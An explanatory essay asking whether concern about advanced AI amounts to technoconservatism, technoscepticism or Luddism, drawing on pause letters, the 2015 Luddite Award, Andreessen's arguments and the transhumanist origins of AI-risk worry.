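# Is concern about advanced AI a form of technoconservatism or technoscepticism?

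## What the labels mean and how they differ from worry about a risk

Concern about advanced AI is the belief that AI at least as capable as humans could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and that this calls for action now. Many people who hold this belief want governments to slow or halt work on the most powerful systems. Opponents often call them Luddites, technophobes or enemies of progress, to which they commonly reply that they favour technology in general but fear this one. Two less familiar labels also come up in this debate: technoconservatism, which is roughly the wish to keep technology from changing human life, and technoscepticism, which is doubt about the claims people make for technology. Someone can hold either view and also think a particular machine is dangerous, but these opinions are separate and rest on different evidence.

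Calls to pause AI attract people of all these kinds. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The AI companies largely ignored it, according to Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025). In October 2025 the institute published the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for prohibiting, for now, the development of AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. More than 71,000 people have signed it.

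Take four invented people who sign a call of this sort.

The first is a transhumanist, meaning she thinks humans should use technology to exceed their present biological limits. She would like to live for several centuries and expects AI to help. She signs because nobody knows how to control a machine much cleverer than its makers, and she fears one could kill her. Her concern about advanced AI involves neither technoconservatism nor technoscepticism.

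The name next to hers belongs to a religious conservative whose position is technoconservatism. He would reject the machine even if engineers proved it harmless. He thinks people should raise children, care for the sick and give counsel for each other, and that something would be lost if a machine did all of this, even if it were perfectly obedient.

A trade unionist objects to the owners of a machine, not to the machine itself, because she expects them to keep the profits and make workers redundant. Her view is scepticism about benefits, which means doubt that a technology will do the good its promoters promise, or that the good will reach the people they promise it to.

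The last signatory thinks AI is oversold. This is scepticism about capabilities, which means doubting that a technology can or will do what its makers and critics say it can. He signs because companies are pushing unreliable software into places where mistakes hurt people, and a pause would give everyone time to notice the problem.

The last two are both technosceptics, but they disagree about how well the technology works. The trade unionist can accept every claim made for it, and the better it works, the more she has to worry about. The capability sceptic believes very few of those claims. He is also further from the transhumanist than anyone else on the list, because her fear depends on AI becoming enormously powerful and he doubts that it will. When people use "technosceptic" loosely to cover both him and the transhumanist, they obscure the most important difference between their views.

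Technophobia, by contrast, is a feeling. It means fear or dislike of advanced technology or complicated devices, or discomfort with them, and some researchers include irrationality in the definition. None of the four has to feel this way to sign, and the transhumanist is very likely more comfortable with technology than her critics are.

The four are made up, but the spread of motives is real. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories of the 2023 letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails, got 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of the respondents had much hope that a six-month pause would happen, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost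 every line" but signed because he thought AI too important to leave to the free market. Others talked about misinformation, lost jobs, concentrated power or bad engineering. One respondent, James Koppel, did worry most about extinction. The sample is tiny and self-selected, so it can't show what share of signatories held each view, but it does show that a signature on a pause letter is poor evidence of the signer's reasons.

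### A word without a settled definition

"Technoconservatism" has no agreed meaning. The term is less common than its counterpart, "techno-progressivism", from which it takes most of its meaning.

The labels "tech-progressive" and "bioconservative" took shape in the 2000s, in arguments about human enhancement. Dale Carrico, then a doctoral student in rhetoric at Berkeley and a fellow of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), wanted to replace the crude contrast between transhumanists and their enemies. In *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"* (2004), he proposed two "sensibilities" instead. Tech-progressives actively support technological development, including the modification of human bodies and minds, and consider it liberating when accountable democratic authorities regulate it so that people share the costs, risks and benefits fairly. The IEET later published an essay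 making it explicit that a development counts as progress only if it advances on scientific and social fronts together. Bioconservatives hesitate about technological development in general and strongly oppose the genetic, prosthetic or cognitive modification of human beings in particular. Carrico found them both on the religious right and among left-wing environmentalists.

Carrico's word in that essay was "bioconservative". "Technoconservative" is the wider term, and a recent reference entry, Greene's *Techno-progressivism* (2025), describes its current use about as well as any source. The entry contrasts technoconservatism with techno-progressivism and treats bioconservatism as one part of technoconservatism. But its descriptions of technoconservatism don't match. One passage says that it "seeks to slow down or even stop the rate of technological progress", while another says that technoconservatives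 advocate "a slower and more cautious approach". The difference is large, because few people have so drastic an aim as stopping progress, while most aircraft engineers would say they want more caution.

The looser version would also settle the dispute by definition. If wanting to go more slowly is enough, then all four signatories, including the transhumanist, are technoconservatives, and calling them that adds nothing to the fact that they signed. A narrower working definition is more useful: technoconservatism is the view that people should preserve existing ways of life, or the human condition as it is, against technological change, *even where the change would be safe*. The last clause matters most because worry about a risk cannot explain an objection to safe change.

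Some people do hold this view. According to The New Atlantis' *Can There Be a Conservative Futurism?*, many in the conservative tradition think technological progress is "often no progress at all", because it leaves people more estranged from nature and from one another. That complaint would apply even if the technology never caused an accident. The same essay argues that conservatism has the resources to offer a constructive vision of technology, so someone's politics or religion isn't enough to show that they are technoconservative.

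### How "Luddite" became an insult

The older label, "Luddite", has a clearer history. The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, first around Nottingham and then in Yorkshire and the North West. They took their name from Ned Ludd, a legendary weaver who supposedly smashed two knitting frames in 1779, and they signed his name to threatening letters. They were protesting about pay, working conditions, child labour and the poor quality of the goods. Mill owners shot at them, Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the courts hanged some and transported others. An essay in The Conversation points out that they were skilled users of the machinery of their day. Their quarrel was with the industrialists who were taking away their living. "Luddite" now means someone who can't work a phone or who rejects new things out of ignorance.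 *Get with the times — here's what a 'Luddite' means today* (Bowman, 2026) describes it as an often derogatory word for "digital dinosaurs and technophobes", though some neo-Luddites have taken it back with pride. The label was already being applied to concern about AI in December 2015, when Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates received a joint nomination for a "Luddite Award" for raising such concerns.

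Of the four signatories, the trade unionist most resembles an actual Luddite. The transhumanist resembles the Luddites least, but is the one critics usually have in mind when they use the word about AI.

In 2004 Carrico objected to calling the opponents of a particular technology "luddites", and his objection still holds up well. He wrote that the label is unfair to the historical Luddites and usually false about the opponents. Nearly all of them knowingly rely on modern medicine and machinery, and many who reject one technology welcome others. His best point is that you can't confidently predict from someone's opposition to the genetic screening of embryos what they think of space elevators, mass automation or the attempt to build true artificial intelligence. "Luddite" doesn't let you guess such things, as a label for an attitude to technology should.

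Carrico supported many of the technologies in question, so he was criticising his own side, which counts in his favour. But his replacement terms have some of the same problem. He defined bioconservatism partly as hesitancy about technology "in general", then conceded a few paragraphs later that many individuals would be bioconservative on one issue and tech-progressive on the next. If people's opinions do vary from one technology to another, a word for a general attitude will misdescribe many of them, even when used politely.

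### What a techno-optimist believes

Philosophers have written more carefully about the opposite view, techno-optimism. John Danaher's *Techno-Optimism* (2022) treats it as a stance, a set of beliefs and attitudes that a person keeps up over time. Techno-optimists are committed to the view that the good prevails over the bad and that technology plays a key part in making it so. The stance varies in strength, depending on whether a person thinks the good prevails already or will do so in future, and whether they think this is certain or only possible with a lot of hard work. Danaher doubts that anyone can defend the strong forms, but he gives a modest defence of a version that rests on what people choose to do with technology.

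Danaher deliberately includes a threshold in his definition of optimism, which requires the good to outweigh the bad. He rejects the simpler idea that an optimist is someone who thinks things are getting better. If everyone in a world that is bad on balance got an extra ice cream each week, and nothing else changed, the world would have improved, but nobody in it would have gained a reason for optimism.

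Another philosopher, Peter Königs, thinks this is the wrong test. Someone who firmly believes that technology will make the world much better is surely a techno-optimist, whatever their view on the total balance of good and evil. In practice, people want to know whether to welcome a technology or restrain it, which calls for comparing the world with it to the world without it. So Königs defines an optimist about a technology as someone who thinks its arrival is preferable to the status quo, given the probability and value of all its possible outcomes.

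Königs considers a technology with roughly an 80% chance of doing good on balance and a 20% chance of wiping out humankind. Someone who accepts these odds expects the technology to turn out well, but Königs still counts them as a pessimist about it because the range of possible outcomes is so unfavourable overall. He leaves open how small the risk of extinction would have to be before we should welcome superintelligent AI.

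On this account, a person can be an optimist about most technologies and a pessimist about one, which is how many people who worry about AI describe themselves. But whether someone counts as an optimist can depend on whether we consider technologies individually or as a whole, a point neither philosopher dwells on. Suppose a woman thinks well of ten technologies and gives an eleventh a one-in-five chance of ending humanity. She is an optimist about ten of the eleven, but her forecast for technology as a whole must include the one-in-five chance of extinction. "I favour technology and fear one exception" is therefore a sensible description of her attitude to individual technologies. It describes her forecast for technology as a whole only if she also expects someone to stop the exception or make it safe.

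Danaher adds, "Optimists can be conservative." An optimist may think that the good prevails now but is at serious risk of being lost, and that people must work hard to maintain the status quo. A person who credits vaccines and electricity with making the present good, and who wants to stop a reckless AI project from ending it, fits his definition of a techno-optimist and also wants to conserve something. She isn't a technoconservative in the sense defined above, because a change she knew to be safe would not trouble her.

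### Four questions that separate the positions

Since the labels overlap, it helps to ask people about the objection itself.

1. What do they object to: one technology, or technology in general?
2. On what ground?
3. Would the objection lapse if someone showed the thing to be safe?
4. Who must prove what?

"Safe" here means only that the system will not cause a catastrophe and will stay under human control. If it also covered keeping one's job or one's faith, nobody would still object once a system was proved safe, and the third question could not be used to sort people by their views.

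| Signatory | Object | Ground | Does it lapse if safe? | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | One technology: AI that humans can't control | It could kill everyone or take over for good | Yes | Developers must show that they can control it |
| Religious conservative | Any technology that takes over or remakes what is properly human, with AI as the extreme case | Human life as it is deserves keeping | No | Promoters must show that it leaves human life intact; safety tests don't address this |
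| Trade unionist | The way owners use technology, AI included | Workers pay and owners gain | No, though a say and a share of the gains might end it | Owners must show who benefits |
| Capability sceptic | Inflated claims, about AI and about other products | It doesn't do what people say it does | Not by itself; he wants to see that it works | Anyone who makes a large claim must support it, whether they are selling AI or predicting doom |

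Nobody in the table objects to technology in general. Even the religious conservative, who comes closest, probably accepts dishwashers and antibiotics. The third column of answers, on whether the objection lapses, most clearly distinguishes worry about a risk from the other positions.

Zoltan Istvan is a real person who closely resembles the invented transhumanist. He founded the Transhumanist Party, campaigned for governor of California in 2026 on a promise of a robot for every household, and says his life's work is to overcome biological death. In *The Only Politician Thinking Clearly About Superintelligence*, an interview with Shapira, he put the chance that AI kills most human beings at 50% or more and said he would look at every way of stopping superintelligence. He said humanity should hold off until it can control such a system or "fully merge with it". The blogger thezvi, who signed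 the 2025 statement, also sets a condition in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He says superintelligence should not be built until the risk of everyone dying, or of humans losing control over the future, is very low, though not necessarily zero.

Merging with machines would settle Istvan's worry, but for the religious conservative it would be about the worst possible outcome. The two can therefore sign the same sentence this year and end up opposed as soon as the engineering succeeds.

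Real signatories don't always object on a single ground, so it helps to ask which objections would remain if the danger were removed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects comments from people who signed the 2025 statement. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, speaks of what scientists must work out in order "to safely advance toward superintelligence". Without the danger, he has no objection left and seems willing to see superintelligence built. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore wants powerful AI tools developed rapidly to cure diseases, so he doesn't oppose technology in general. But he calls the creation of superintelligent machines unnecessary as well as "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". His moral objection would presumably remain without the danger, unless he thinks creating them is immoral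 *because* it is dangerous. One comment isn't enough to tell. Walter Kim, another evangelical, mostly stresses control and the good that AI could do, and sounds closer to Bengio than to the invented conservative.

The transhumanist, the trade unionist and the conservative can all support the 2025 statement as worded. Its signatories want the prohibition to stand until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". The transhumanist is waiting for the scientific consensus. The trade unionist can withhold her buy-in until she sees the terms, and the conservative can withhold his permanently. The statement leaves less room for disagreement about the burden of proof, since developers may not proceed until the case for safety is made. This is close to the precautionary principle, a family of rules that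 allow or require action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, denied that it was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and described it as a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is a fair account of the safety condition, but it omits the need for public buy-in, which would let the public refuse a system that every scientist had judged safe.

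Such a group finds it harder to agree on a longer text. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the campaign group Pause AI among its supporters, and it repeats the conditional prohibition on superintelligence. Its preamble, which the petition page *Say No To Reckless AI* reproduces, includes a complaint about "an influential fringe" that advocates "altering or replacing humanity itself". Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, which backs the declaration, goes further in *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human" Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), where he accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". The trade unionist and the religious conservative could sign the declaration without much trouble. The transhumanist agrees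 with its prohibition on superintelligence, but to sign it she would have to endorse a complaint about people like her.

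## The view that concern about AI is opposition to progress

Some critics would call a transhumanist an enemy of progress for worrying about AI, even if she hopes to live for centuries with its help. Their case is better than that insult makes it sound. They argue from the motives behind such concern, its effects, or the pattern it fits.

The argument by motive is that people who worry about AI dislike technology and cite safety because it sounds more respectable. The argument by effect is that, whatever they intend, they frighten voters, investors and legislators, and so help the people who do dislike technology. The argument by pattern is that their warnings resemble what people once said about cars, electric light and the internet, so concern about AI is one more panic.

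The strongest argument that concern about AI is opposition to progress is based on its effects, so it doesn't depend on knowing anyone's motives. Suppose hospitals could use AI to prevent a million deaths a year. If a campaign delayed this by a year, a million more people would die, whether the campaigners were Luddites or transhumanists. Someone making this argument can add that people who block useful technologies rarely say they oppose progress, and instead say the technology isn't safe yet. On this view, we should judge a movement by what it delays rather than wait for it to admit that it opposes progress.

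This sum leaves out any lives the delay might save. If the transhumanist is right that a machine nobody can control might kill everyone, a year's delay could be worth even that loss. The argument by effect therefore depends on how real the danger is, and the people who make it have usually decided that the danger is remote or imaginary.

### The Luddite Award of 2015

In December 2015, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that campaigns for policies favouring innovation, nominated Musk, Hawking and Gates for a Luddite Award. It entered them jointly as "alarmists", one of ten nominees that year.

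ITIF used all three arguments. On motive, ITIF (2015) wrote that neo-Luddites seek a world "largely free of risk, innovation, or uncontrolled change". Its president, Robert Atkinson, blamed "misunderstood self-interest or misbegotten ideology" in ITIF's (2015) announcement of the nominees. On pattern, he said that "paranoia about evil machines" had circulated in popular culture for more than 200 years, and he listed that year's films with robot villains. On effect, The Kurzweil Library's *AI 'alarmists' nominated for 2015 'Luddite Award'* (2015) reports his argument that talk of doomsday makes it harder for legislators and scientists to support AI research, and that funding could dry up except for money spent on controlling AI.

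The other nominees had little in common. They included states that limited automatic number-plate readers, a paper industry that opposed electronic labels, and campaigners against autonomous weapons. The 2014 award, a year earlier, had gone to four states that stopped Musk's own company Tesla from opening stores to sell its cars directly. Maynard (2015) points out in *Why a famous technologist is being branded a Luddite* that another of Musk's companies, SpaceX, launched and landed a rocket on the day he was nominated.

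Three days later Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, published a reply, *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites* (2015). They pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the views ITIF was attacking. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of the computer age, had warned that machines more capable than humans could be a problem for humanity. If Turing, Wiener, Gates and Musk are all Luddites, Russell and Tegmark wrote, "then the word has lost its meaning". They said they wanted to keep AI research going, rather than slow it, by making sure that AI stays beneficial.

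In January 2016 the alarmists won the award with 27% of a public vote. ITIF (2016) quoted Atkinson as saying that "of course" neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but that these pioneers had "given aid and comfort" to a neo-Luddite impulse in society. He also called Musk "the antithesis of a Luddite" in a remark to CNET that ITIF republished. He said it was "not inappropriate" to ask for safe and responsible development, but that "the problem is their tone scares people."

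With that, Atkinson gave up the argument about motive, at least for the most famous people on his list. ITIF defined a Luddite as "someone who seeks to hold back the introduction of new technologies", according to Raw Story's *Tech think-tank calls Tesla's Elon Musk a 'luddite'* (2015), but by Atkinson's own account Musk wasn't trying to do that. That left the claim that Musk had helped Luddites, which doesn't make him one if he did it by accident.

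### How much the reply answered

Russell and Tegmark give a reply that is hard to rebut when critics attribute concern about AI to hostility towards it. People who have spent their careers building AI, and a man who had just put $10 million into research on keeping it beneficial, don't seem hostile to it.

Temperament may still play some part in concern about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped bring about the AI boom of the 2010s, left Google in 2023 over his fears about where AI was heading. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports his view that techno-utopians and techno-pessimists differ more in mood than on technical matters, and that he is "mildly depressed". Critics can fairly quote that, but Hinton spent his career working on AI, and pessimism about how a technology will turn out is different from dislike of technology.

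Russell and Tegmark's answer to the argument by effect is weaker. They pointed out that AI had attracted more investment than ever in the two years since the debate intensified, including the billion dollars committed to OpenAI, which Musk had helped to found. The warnings had evidently not stopped investment from growing, but nobody knows how much more it would have grown without them, and investors had other reasons to be excited about AI at the time. Citing Musk's $10 million and a further $15 million from the Leverhulme Foundation does not help either, because both went to research on keeping AI beneficial, which is roughly the kind of funding Atkinson expected to continue.

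Their better reply, made almost in passing, was that accidents also frighten the public. If nobody works out how to control AI systems, they wrote, failures like the "Flash Crash", a sudden collapse in share prices in 2010, could reduce public confidence and slow research. On this view, safety research protects progress, and people who discourage it put progress at risk. This is only a forecast, as Atkinson's was, but it addresses his own concern that progress will slow.

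Later events favour Atkinson in one respect, because worry about AI did turn into pressure to stop some of it. In 2015 Russell and Tegmark denied wanting to slow AI research, but in 2023 Tegmark's institute asked for a six-month pause, and in 2025 Russell signed its call for a prohibition on superintelligence. However, AI research kept its funding, and the enormous changes in AI systems over that period give the worriers a reason for new demands that has nothing to do with disliking technology. ITIF had also relied on the claim that dangerous machines were "a long, long way off". That was a respectable opinion in 2015, but it is much harder to defend now that, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, OpenAI's leaders are proposing shared limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip humans.

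These arguments do not refute Atkinson's complaint about tone. A doctor who reports a rare side effect of a vaccine encourages people who hate all vaccines, but it would be unreasonable to call her an anti-vaccine campaigner, and whether she should have kept quiet depends mostly on whether the side effect is real. Still, she could report it in a way that frightens people more than her evidence warrants. Musk's talk of "summoning the demon", which Atkinson singled out, is open to that criticism even if Musk was right to be worried.

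A more recent version of the argument by effect is based on actual deaths. City Journal's *The Techlash is Silly. We Still Have to Address It* blames resistance to data centres and driverless taxis on misplaced fear, on incumbents who exploit it, and on AI's own builders, who keep predicting upheaval. New York's governor dropped a plan to allow driverless taxis outside New York City, and a drivers' group supported by Uber welcomed the decision. More than 40,000 Americans die on the roads each year, and Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer crashes that injure people than human drivers do. If fear keeps these cars off the road, people will die as a result. But the article makes a better case against loose talk about unemployment than against concern about advanced AI, because the predictions it quotes are about lost jobs, not extinction. Taxi drivers would also have known that driverless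 taxis threatened their work without hearing it from an AI executive.

### One more panic

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, set out the argument by pattern at length in a 2013 law review article about "technopanics", by which he means intense public, political and academic reactions to a new technology, especially one that young people use. He thinks these fears keep coming back because people are nostalgic, bad news sells, and some interest groups gain from alarm, regardless of the size of the danger. He worries that frightened legislators then write rules against harms that haven't happened, and would rather let people experiment and adapt. The article was mostly about online safety, privacy and cybersecurity, but Thierer has since applied the argument to AI.

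Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI, brought this view to a much bigger audience with *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. He wrote that every technology that mattered set off a moral panic, and that AI has set off another. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on technology, said much the same in September 2026, telling the interviewers in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, "I think this is becoming a panic."

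Andreessen admits that a panic can form around a legitimate concern, which limits what the pattern can prove. Thierer's causes explain how a false fear could spread, but a true one would spread in the same way, since newspapers favor bad news whether or not it's accurate. How much the record of past technology should reassure us is a large, separate question, which neither the signs of panic nor the age of the story can settle. Atkinson pointed to two centuries of popular culture and Andreessen to the myth of Prometheus, but an old story can still come true, as novelists wrote about moon landings long before engineers achieved one.

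So Andreessen has to argue about AI itself. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill people a "category error", because AI is code, isn't alive and has no goals. This is his weakest argument. A chess program isn't alive either, yet it can beat every human player. The fear of losing control of AI requires only a machine that is very good at bringing about a result its makers didn't want. He makes a stronger point when he asks what would falsify the fear and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. People who want AI halted until it is safe should answer those questions.

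In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October 2023, Andreessen (2023) wrote that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that letting people die whom AI could have saved is "a form of murder". He also claimed that a campaign against technology had been demoralising society for six decades under various names. These included "existential risk", "sustainability", "Precautionary Principle", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management", according to the list reproduced in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). He described these enemies as bad ideas, "not bad people", in a passage quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*.

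Andreessen put risk management on the same list as "de-growth", the idea that rich economies should shrink. This blurs the difference between people who want less technology and people who want it to work. Airlines and hospitals practise risk management every day, and their customers welcome it. The critic at Axios thought Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had stopped before the list. Marcus replied as the founder of two AI companies in *Anyone catch Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist" Manifesto?*. He called himself a techno-optimist too, and said that reaching a good future means working on the risks instead of treating the people who recognise them as the enemy.

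### Bootleggers and Baptists

By 2023 the companies building AI were also warning about it, which the label "Luddite" couldn't explain. Andreessen found a better explanation in the economics of regulation. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described two groups that supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists thought Sunday drinking was wrong, and they gave politicians a moral reason to pass the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the legal shops closed on Sundays so that they could profit from that day's trade.

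Andreessen moves the story to 1920s Prohibition and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI is dangerous. His bootleggers are, in words that Fisher and Severini quote, "CEOs who stand to make more money" if regulation creates a cartel of approved AI suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. He says that reformers got a law after the 2008 financial crisis to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", and that those banks are now much larger. He expects the same result for AI "even when the Baptists are right".

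Bootleggers grew rich from Prohibition, but alcohol still damaged people's livers. The comparison with Prohibition shows that sincere people can lend credibility to a rule that someone else has shaped for profit, so it is a reason to read the rule closely and ask who gains from each clause. The profits of AI companies are not evidence either way about whether AI could kill everyone.

The argument also applies to the people who use it. Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups, and any barrier to entry that regulation created would hurt them, so if a financial interest were enough to discredit an opinion, it would discredit his too. He says himself that attacking people's motives isn't enough. But a few paragraphs later he counts professional AI safety researchers among the bootleggers because, he says, they are "paid to be doomers", and he compares the movement to a cult. By that standard, nobody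 who studies a danger for a living could be believed about it, including most epidemiologists.

Andrew Ng is a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain and the online course company Coursera. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) says he respects the "intellectual honesty" of someone who sincerely fears human extinction, though he deeply disagrees. He criticises organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. He cites a large study by a British group, which found that warnings of extinction mostly failed to alarm people. Messages about AI in warfare and environmental damage worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. He also accuses big AI companies of talking up the danger to block the free distribution of open-source rivals. He compares all this with the fear of nuclear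 power, which he blames on oil companies.

Here the accusation has changed from disliking technology to being insincere. That may be true of some campaigners. A group that privately fears extinction but campaigns about data centres' water use because water polls better is misleading people about its reasons. But testing messages is weak evidence of insincerity, since people who run vaccination campaigns also test their messages, and they believe in vaccines. Ng's phrase "the anti-AI coalition" also undoes some of his own care, because it can lead readers to group the honest worrier he respects with the lobbyists he doesn't.

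The bootlegger charge resurfaced on 30 November 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan for regulating AI. According to VandeHei and Allen, he wants Congress to consider compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to develop the next one. He also suggested that the government should have the power to block training or releases. Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to serve itself. He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. An audit costing, say, five million dollars would barely affect Anthropic, but a start-up may have to close. He added that such rules don't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

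This is a serious objection to a badly drafted law, and how far it applies depends on which models the law covers. Sacks seems to accept that. In October he had written that some ideas in a bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which he expected to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually. A higher threshold would meet his objection but exempt more of the smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about those too, especially those anyone can download and alter.

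Sacks doesn't object to slowing down in itself. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the two companies they could simply agree not to build superintelligence if they didn't want it. He rejected suspending antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and replacing product liability with an approval process. His advice is harder to follow than it sounds, because an agreement between competitors not to make something is the kind of agreement that raises antitrust concerns.

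It's hard to see how one person could be guilty of both seeking a protected market for AI and being a Luddite, since anyone who wants that market wants to sell a lot of AI. Both charges could be true only of a coalition, with Luddites as the Baptists and AI companies as the bootleggers, and the charge against each member would then need its own evidence. In Amodei's case the evidence is mixed. His company would gain from rules that its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. But it has also put back its release schedule and delayed training its next model by six weeks, which no law required. This must have set the company back somewhat, although a company near the front of the race can wait more easily.

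People who want AI regulated also worry about regulatory capture. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is a fool to say that no regulation is needed, but also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. He sees the danger of capture as a reason to have someone other than these companies write the rules.

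## The view that one can favour technology and fear advanced AI

Many people accused of opposing progress say they object only to advanced AI, because it is dangerous, and would stop objecting if it were made safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who are about as alarmed as anyone, argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that a superintelligent AI made with anything like today's methods would kill us all. Yet on the book's website they say they are not anti-technology. They publicly advocate nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope that future medicine can revive them), technology to make humans more intelligent, and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. If a "mad invention" endangers only customers who understand the risk, they would let those customers decide whether to use it. They even applaud some technologies that hurt bystanders,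 such as the coal that gave many Londoners lung cancer while Britain industrialised, because they think industrialisation left the world better off.

Most people who worry about technology would not go that far. Anyone who accepts the London bargain can't be objecting to AI merely because it is new or because some people will get hurt. Yudkowsky and Soares object because of the scope of the gamble. Industrialisation left its survivors richer, but extinction would leave nobody to benefit. They add that the field is immature and the odds are awful, and their case needs this second claim as much as the first. Almost any powerful technology has some minute chance of ending humanity, so objecting on scope alone would rule out far too much. Someone could agree with them about London and about extinction, put the danger from AI at one in a billion, and reasonably build it.

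Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, is also afraid of AI, but his company builds it. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) writes that he came to this view reluctantly. Technology had always fascinated him, and he was a technology journalist before he worked in AI. The campaign group PauseAI, by contrast, wants development to stop, but it too rejects the label "anti-AI". It complained about the label in a comment on Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and the guide now has a note saying that not all the groups it covers oppose all forms of AI.

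People who favour technology but fear advanced AI are sometimes asked whether they are Luddites. A common answer is that they want a world without powerful unsafe AI, just as people who worry about bridge safety want a world without unsafe bridges. The analogy fairly describes what would satisfy them, but it understates their demand. Engineers know how to build a safe bridge, so insisting on one adds some time and expense. Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody yet knows how to build a safe superintelligence. A campaigner who believed the same about bridges over a particular river would oppose building any there until someone learned how, even if she liked bridges.

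### Transhumanist origins

Several of the people who first worked out the fear of advanced AI in detail also wanted more from technology than almost anyone else. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make. In his original paper, he added in the same sentence that this would hold only if the machine were docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

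Transhumanists took up the hope, and some also took up the worry. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler published a book about molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things by placing individual atoms. He and Christine Peterson founded the Foresight Institute that year to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use. Bostrom thinks nanotechnology could help abolish most disease and ageing but could also rapidly produce vast arsenals. Enthusiasts argued about these prospects on the mailing list of the Extropy Institute, which listed "boundless expansion" and "dynamic optimism" among its principles. In 1998 Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, and in 2014 Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the fear of uncontrolled AI to a wide audience.

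Bostrom is not a neutral source, because he helped to lead the movement whose history he was writing. But he doesn't claim that its members agreed about AI. Some expected an intelligence explosion, while others thought AI would probably never cause very sudden change. Turing and Wiener had also voiced fears about advanced AI before there was an organised transhumanist movement.

In *Raised in Technophilia*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes how he, a technology enthusiast, became afraid. His father used to say that modern regulators would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to predictions that the Earth was running out of resources. He grew up thinking of scientists and engineers as the good guys and of the people who had fought vaccination and steam engines as the bad guys. When anyone told him that technology has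 risks as well as benefits, he assumed they wanted either to win easy applause or to regulate the technology out of existence.

He began to doubt this in 1997 or 1998, during an argument about nanotechnology. Some fellow enthusiasts said it would be easy to defend against, using unassailable walls of diamond-like material. He pointed out that diamond doesn't withstand a nuclear weapon and that attackers had had the advantage since 1945. By the end of the debate he had realised for the first time that everyone might die.

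He then decided to go "full steam ahead on AI" so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. He had already been planning to build AI, so only his reason changed. He later concluded that the decision was a mistake.

Yudkowsky wrote this memoir ten years afterwards to teach a lesson about clear thinking, so it may make the events seem tidier than they were. Still, it is hard to read it as the work of a man who disliked technology and needed an excuse. In the same essay, he still complains that American regulators approve drugs too slowly, citing an estimate that their longer process prevents 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000 to 120,000. One reader objected that the estimate leaves out the quack medicines that nobody tries to sell because the regulator exists. That is a good objection, but it suggests only that Yudkowsky was too hostile to regulation.

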